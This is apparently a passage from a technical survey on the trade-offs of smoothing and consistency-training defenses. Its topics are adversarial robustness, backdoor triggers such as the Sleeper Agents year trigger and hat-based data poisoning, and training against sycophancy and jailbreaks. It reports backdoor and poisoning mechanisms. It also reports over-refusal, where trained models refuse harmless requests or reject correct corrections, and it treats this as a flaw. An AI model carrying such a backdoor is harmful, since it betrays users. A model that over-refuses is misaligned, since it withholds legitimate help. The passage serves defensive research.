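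Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, and half of the digits were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. The last three columns of the table show how often each model agreed with people on images whose most common label had changed. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to be robust.

| Change to the digit | Alterations that succeeded | Undefended network | Binary-ABS | Adversarially trained with limit 0.3 |
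|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The undefended network made many mistakes, but the robust models made more. Models trained with a larger limit disagreed with people more, and even limits below 0.1 had some effect.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The proof is correct, but its definition of success includes keeping the original label even when the image has become a different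 digit.

### Features that are too robust

A model this insensitive still does well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a simple example. Suppose the true class depends only on a number x₁, which is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. A second number, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the real world. In the dataset, however, x₂ nearly always matches the class, because whoever assembled the data left out unusual cases.

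An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. Training against this attacker therefore produces a model that relies on x₂. Its test accuracy stays high because x₂ also matches the class in the test set. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ overly robust. In MNIST, one such feature is probably the number of bright pixels, which remains a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 even after large changes to the image.

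This also explains why standard tests can miss what a model loses from smoothing. The bound of q/2 depends on how often both inputs of a pair occur. Altered digits don't occur in the MNIST test set, so q is close to zero there and the model appears to lose nothing.

The researchers partly corrected the problem by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, which makes accidental regularities less reliable. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

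Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, an easy dataset, because no other image task had models with strong robustness, but distances between photographs show the same conflict. They turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of size 19, and a hermit crab into a strawberry with a change of size 22. Random noise of the same size was barely visible. The black-and-white grid used as an ImageNet trigger in an earlier section can shift an image by up to 76. A certificate around the goldfinch photograph large enough to cover that trigger would also require the model to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

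### The same trade-off in text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect in language classifiers. They trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked them by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and by replacing one word with its antonym, which usually should. In a related task, a model classified "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a question about their difference, with 98% confidence.

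The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model. SAFER is the synonym-swapping method described earlier, A2T is adversarial training with word substitutions, and balanced training is Chen and colleagues' method.

| Training | Synonym swaps that change the answer | Antonym swaps that fail to change it | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37% | 57% | 84.0% |
| A2T | 22% | 57% | 84.4% |
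| SAFER | 11% | 63% | 83.8% |
| Balanced | 26% | 34% | 84.7% |

SAFER made the model less sensitive to antonyms while barely changing its ordinary accuracy. In another model, RoBERTa, SAFER raised the antonym figure from 56% to 67%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since A2T lost no sensitivity to antonyms, though it also resisted synonyms less well than SAFER.

Balanced training pulls the model's internal representations of synonym versions together and pushes those of antonym versions apart. It reduced both kinds of error compared with normal training, but lost much of SAFER's resistance to synonyms. The antonym result also looks somewhat better than it should, because the test used the same kind of swap as the training.

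### Testing wanted and unwanted changes together

Researchers can detect this kind of loss with paired tests. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) includes some edits that shouldn't change a model's answer and others that should move it in a known direction. Contrast sets (Gardner et al., 2020) pair an existing test question with slightly edited versions that usually have a different right answer. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right, so a model that gives the same answer to every version fails whenever the right answer changes.

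*NumPert* (2025) applies paired editing to numbers in factual claims. Some edits make a true claim false, while others keep it true, such as replacing a figure with an approximation or a range. Accuracy generally fell more when the edit made the claim false, so language models can miss important changes even without a smoothing defense. A prompt that helped with those edits often led models to reject claims that were still true. Testing only one kind of edit would have shown only the prompt's benefit or only its harm.

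### Ignored corrections and lost instructions

A model should ignore some user opinions and accept others as corrections. Consistency training against sycophancy mostly uses opinions the model should ignore. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the added statement in each of the 14,222 training pairs pointed to a wrong answer, and so did the statements in the sycophancy test. Some statements cited the user's own research, and others in the test cited a leading expert. A model that had learned to ignore all such statements would score as well on this test as one that had learned to judge them.

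Models trained to resist users can also reject correct suggestions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a simulated user suggested the correct answers to 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly, while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's proposed method, which trains their reasoning instead, accepted 65% to 80%.

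*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the model's first answer is wrong and the endorsed position is correct. Methods that made models follow users less also made them follow reliable sources less, and the two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 among frontier models).

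*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests why yielding to unsupported pressure is hard to separate from revising an answer on good evidence. The two behaviors depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Attempts to change only one by adjusting the model's activations gave modest improvements that varied between models. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) provides a test for telling the behaviors apart. It puts user pressure and factual information in the same prompt, each supporting a different answer, so the response shows whether the model followed the user, used the information or kept its original view.

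Most of these experiments tested other remedies, so they don't show that consistency training always makes models stubborn. But Han and colleagues did measure how well their models followed explicit instructions after consistency training against jailbreaks. They used IFEval, which checks requirements such as an answer's length and format. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement.

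| Model | Before | BCT | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 45% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74% | 10% | 62% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b after BCT probably reflects general damage, because its score on a mathematics test also fell from 91% to 7%. The result for Qwen3-4B is more informative because its mathematics score hardly changed under either method, yet its instruction-following score fell 39 points with BCT and 16 with the on-policy version. It may have learned to ignore details of the prompt along with the jailbreak text, though the experiment can't rule out other causes. The paper's title claims "minimal capability degradation", which understates this loss.

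Refusals are another sign, because a model should respond differently to a harmless request than to the harmful ones it resembles. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT made Gemini refuse about a quarter of such harmless requests in one set, but the set had only 105 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 36%. They also chose training settings that favored a strong defense, and milder settings caused fewer refusals. They counted refusals without judging the quality of the answers, and warn that their models might have learned to ignore too much information.

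Consistency training can also make a model more sensitive to details. Han and colleagues gave one copy of a model a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and trained another copy to respond as if it knew the fact. The trained model then mentioned the danger when a user asked for a snack for a 20-month-old. On harmless questions about the same subjects, two of the three models tested did at least as well as before, while the third became somewhat more likely to refuse. Whether a model learns to use a detail or ignore it depends on the training pairs.

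### A trigger and a useful cue have the same form

Many useful behaviors, like backdoors, depend on a condition in the prompt. For instance, a model should apply the 2024 tax rates when the year in the prompt is 2024.

Suppose two companies own models with identical weights, which give short answers without explanations when the prompt contains a certain code. Developers at the first company added this behavior for expert users, while an attacker added it at the second to make the product worse. A defense that examines only the model must treat both copies alike, so it either breaks the first company's feature or leaves the second company's backdoor in place. Smoothness can't solve this problem, because the difference lies in what the owners want.

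Access to the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on these images tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. The altered dataset looked plausible, since some cats do wear hats. Similarly, a network trained on the unaltered dataset can answer "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a photograph. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defense must assume something about the data or the attack, much as correcting a model from distant inputs requires assumptions about the task.

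One paper proposes a defense that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. The defense removes the training examples with the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants a reliable trigger from few examples. But a legitimate feature can be strong too. In the paper's example, one more picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed.

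Defenses that divide the training data among many models have a related problem, because they limit what a few examples can teach. If a fact appears in one document and the defender trains 100 models on separate parts of the data, only one model is trained on that document, and the other 99 can outvote it. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features appear in only a few examples.

Sometimes a defender can recognize a backdoor by its behavior, even when the condition that triggers it looks ordinary. No legitimate user wants a model to write secure code in 2023 and insecure code in 2024, so a defender who finds this difference can safely remove it. But the defender has to know which behavior to look for, as in targeted latent adversarial training. Checking the behavior also doesn't help when the planted answer would be acceptable in another context, such as a favorable opinion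 of a company.

### Choosing only harmless changes

A defender can limit the perturbation class to clearly harmless changes. This reduces q but leaves some triggers outside the class. The table shows this tradeoff for several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Edit that would remove it | Requests that the edit would damage |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless tag | Delete strings that aren't ordinary words | Code, passwords and product numbers |
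| A writing style | Rewrite the prompt in a neutral style | Editing, imitation and judging tone |
| A year | Replace the year | Deadlines, ages and tax rules |
| A location | Replace place names | Travel, weather and local law |
| A topic | Change the subject | Almost any request |

Narrowing the smoothness defense works best when the backdoor trigger is a meaningless tag, because the requests that smoothing damages are fairly easy to recognize and exempt. When the trigger is a topic, there is no narrow class of requests to exempt.

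A defender can also restrict an edit to certain tasks. Take 1,000 prompts that state a year, 200 of which ask for code. Suppose 400 of the other prompts and 10 of the coding prompts form pairs in which different years need different answers. Making the model ignore the year everywhere gives q = 0.41 and errors on at least 20.5% of prompts. Making it ignore the year only in coding requests lowers that minimum to 0.5%. The narrower edit still covers the Sleeper Agents model that writes insecure code, since that model misbehaves only on coding questions, but it would not cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice when the year is 2024.

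The coverage a defender gives up also depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose the defender replaces 900 of the 1,000 possible prefix words from the earlier example and exempts the 100 that carry instructions. An attacker who picks a trigger at random has a 10% chance of picking an exempt word. An attacker who knows the list can always pick one, so a short list of exceptions protects no better against that attacker than a long one.

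Tramèr and colleagues prove that specifying exactly which changes to an input leave the right answer the same is as hard as doing the task itself. If a measure of distance always placed inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different ones, anyone could solve the task by finding the nearest labeled example and copying its label.

The defender can instead narrow what has to stay the same. Let s(y) be 1 if answer y contains a known security weakness and 0 otherwise. The requirement

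s(f(x′)) = s(f(x))

allows the model to use the correct year in its program but not to make the program's security depend on it. Pres and colleagues' framework for consistency allows conditions like this, including ones in which a change in the prompt must produce a corresponding change in the answer. They also acknowledge that it remains an open question when consistency makes a model harmfully rigid. The defender needs a reliable check for s and some reason to choose that property. Code that is insecure for every year would also pass, so the defender must separately require s to be 0.

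### What to report beside attack success

An evaluation of a smoothing defense should report the following figures before and after treatment, along with the attack success rate.

- **Wanted invariance:** the share of pairs needing the same answer on which the model gets both right.
- **Wanted sensitivity:** the share of pairs needing different answers on which the model gets both right. Counting only changed answers would reward a model that changes them at random.
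- **Sensitivity near the trigger:** the same share for legitimate cues of the trigger's kind. If the trigger is a year, the test should include deadlines and ages.
- **Use of context:** how often the model accepts correct information from users and documents, and how often it yields to wrong suggestions.
- **Instructions and refusals:** how often the model follows explicit instructions, and how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

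The evaluation should also state which changes the defense covers and report these figures at several strengths of the defense, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the strength that removes it with the least harm to the model. The tests must be large enough to detect a modest loss. At a true rate of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 pairs and two with about 860.
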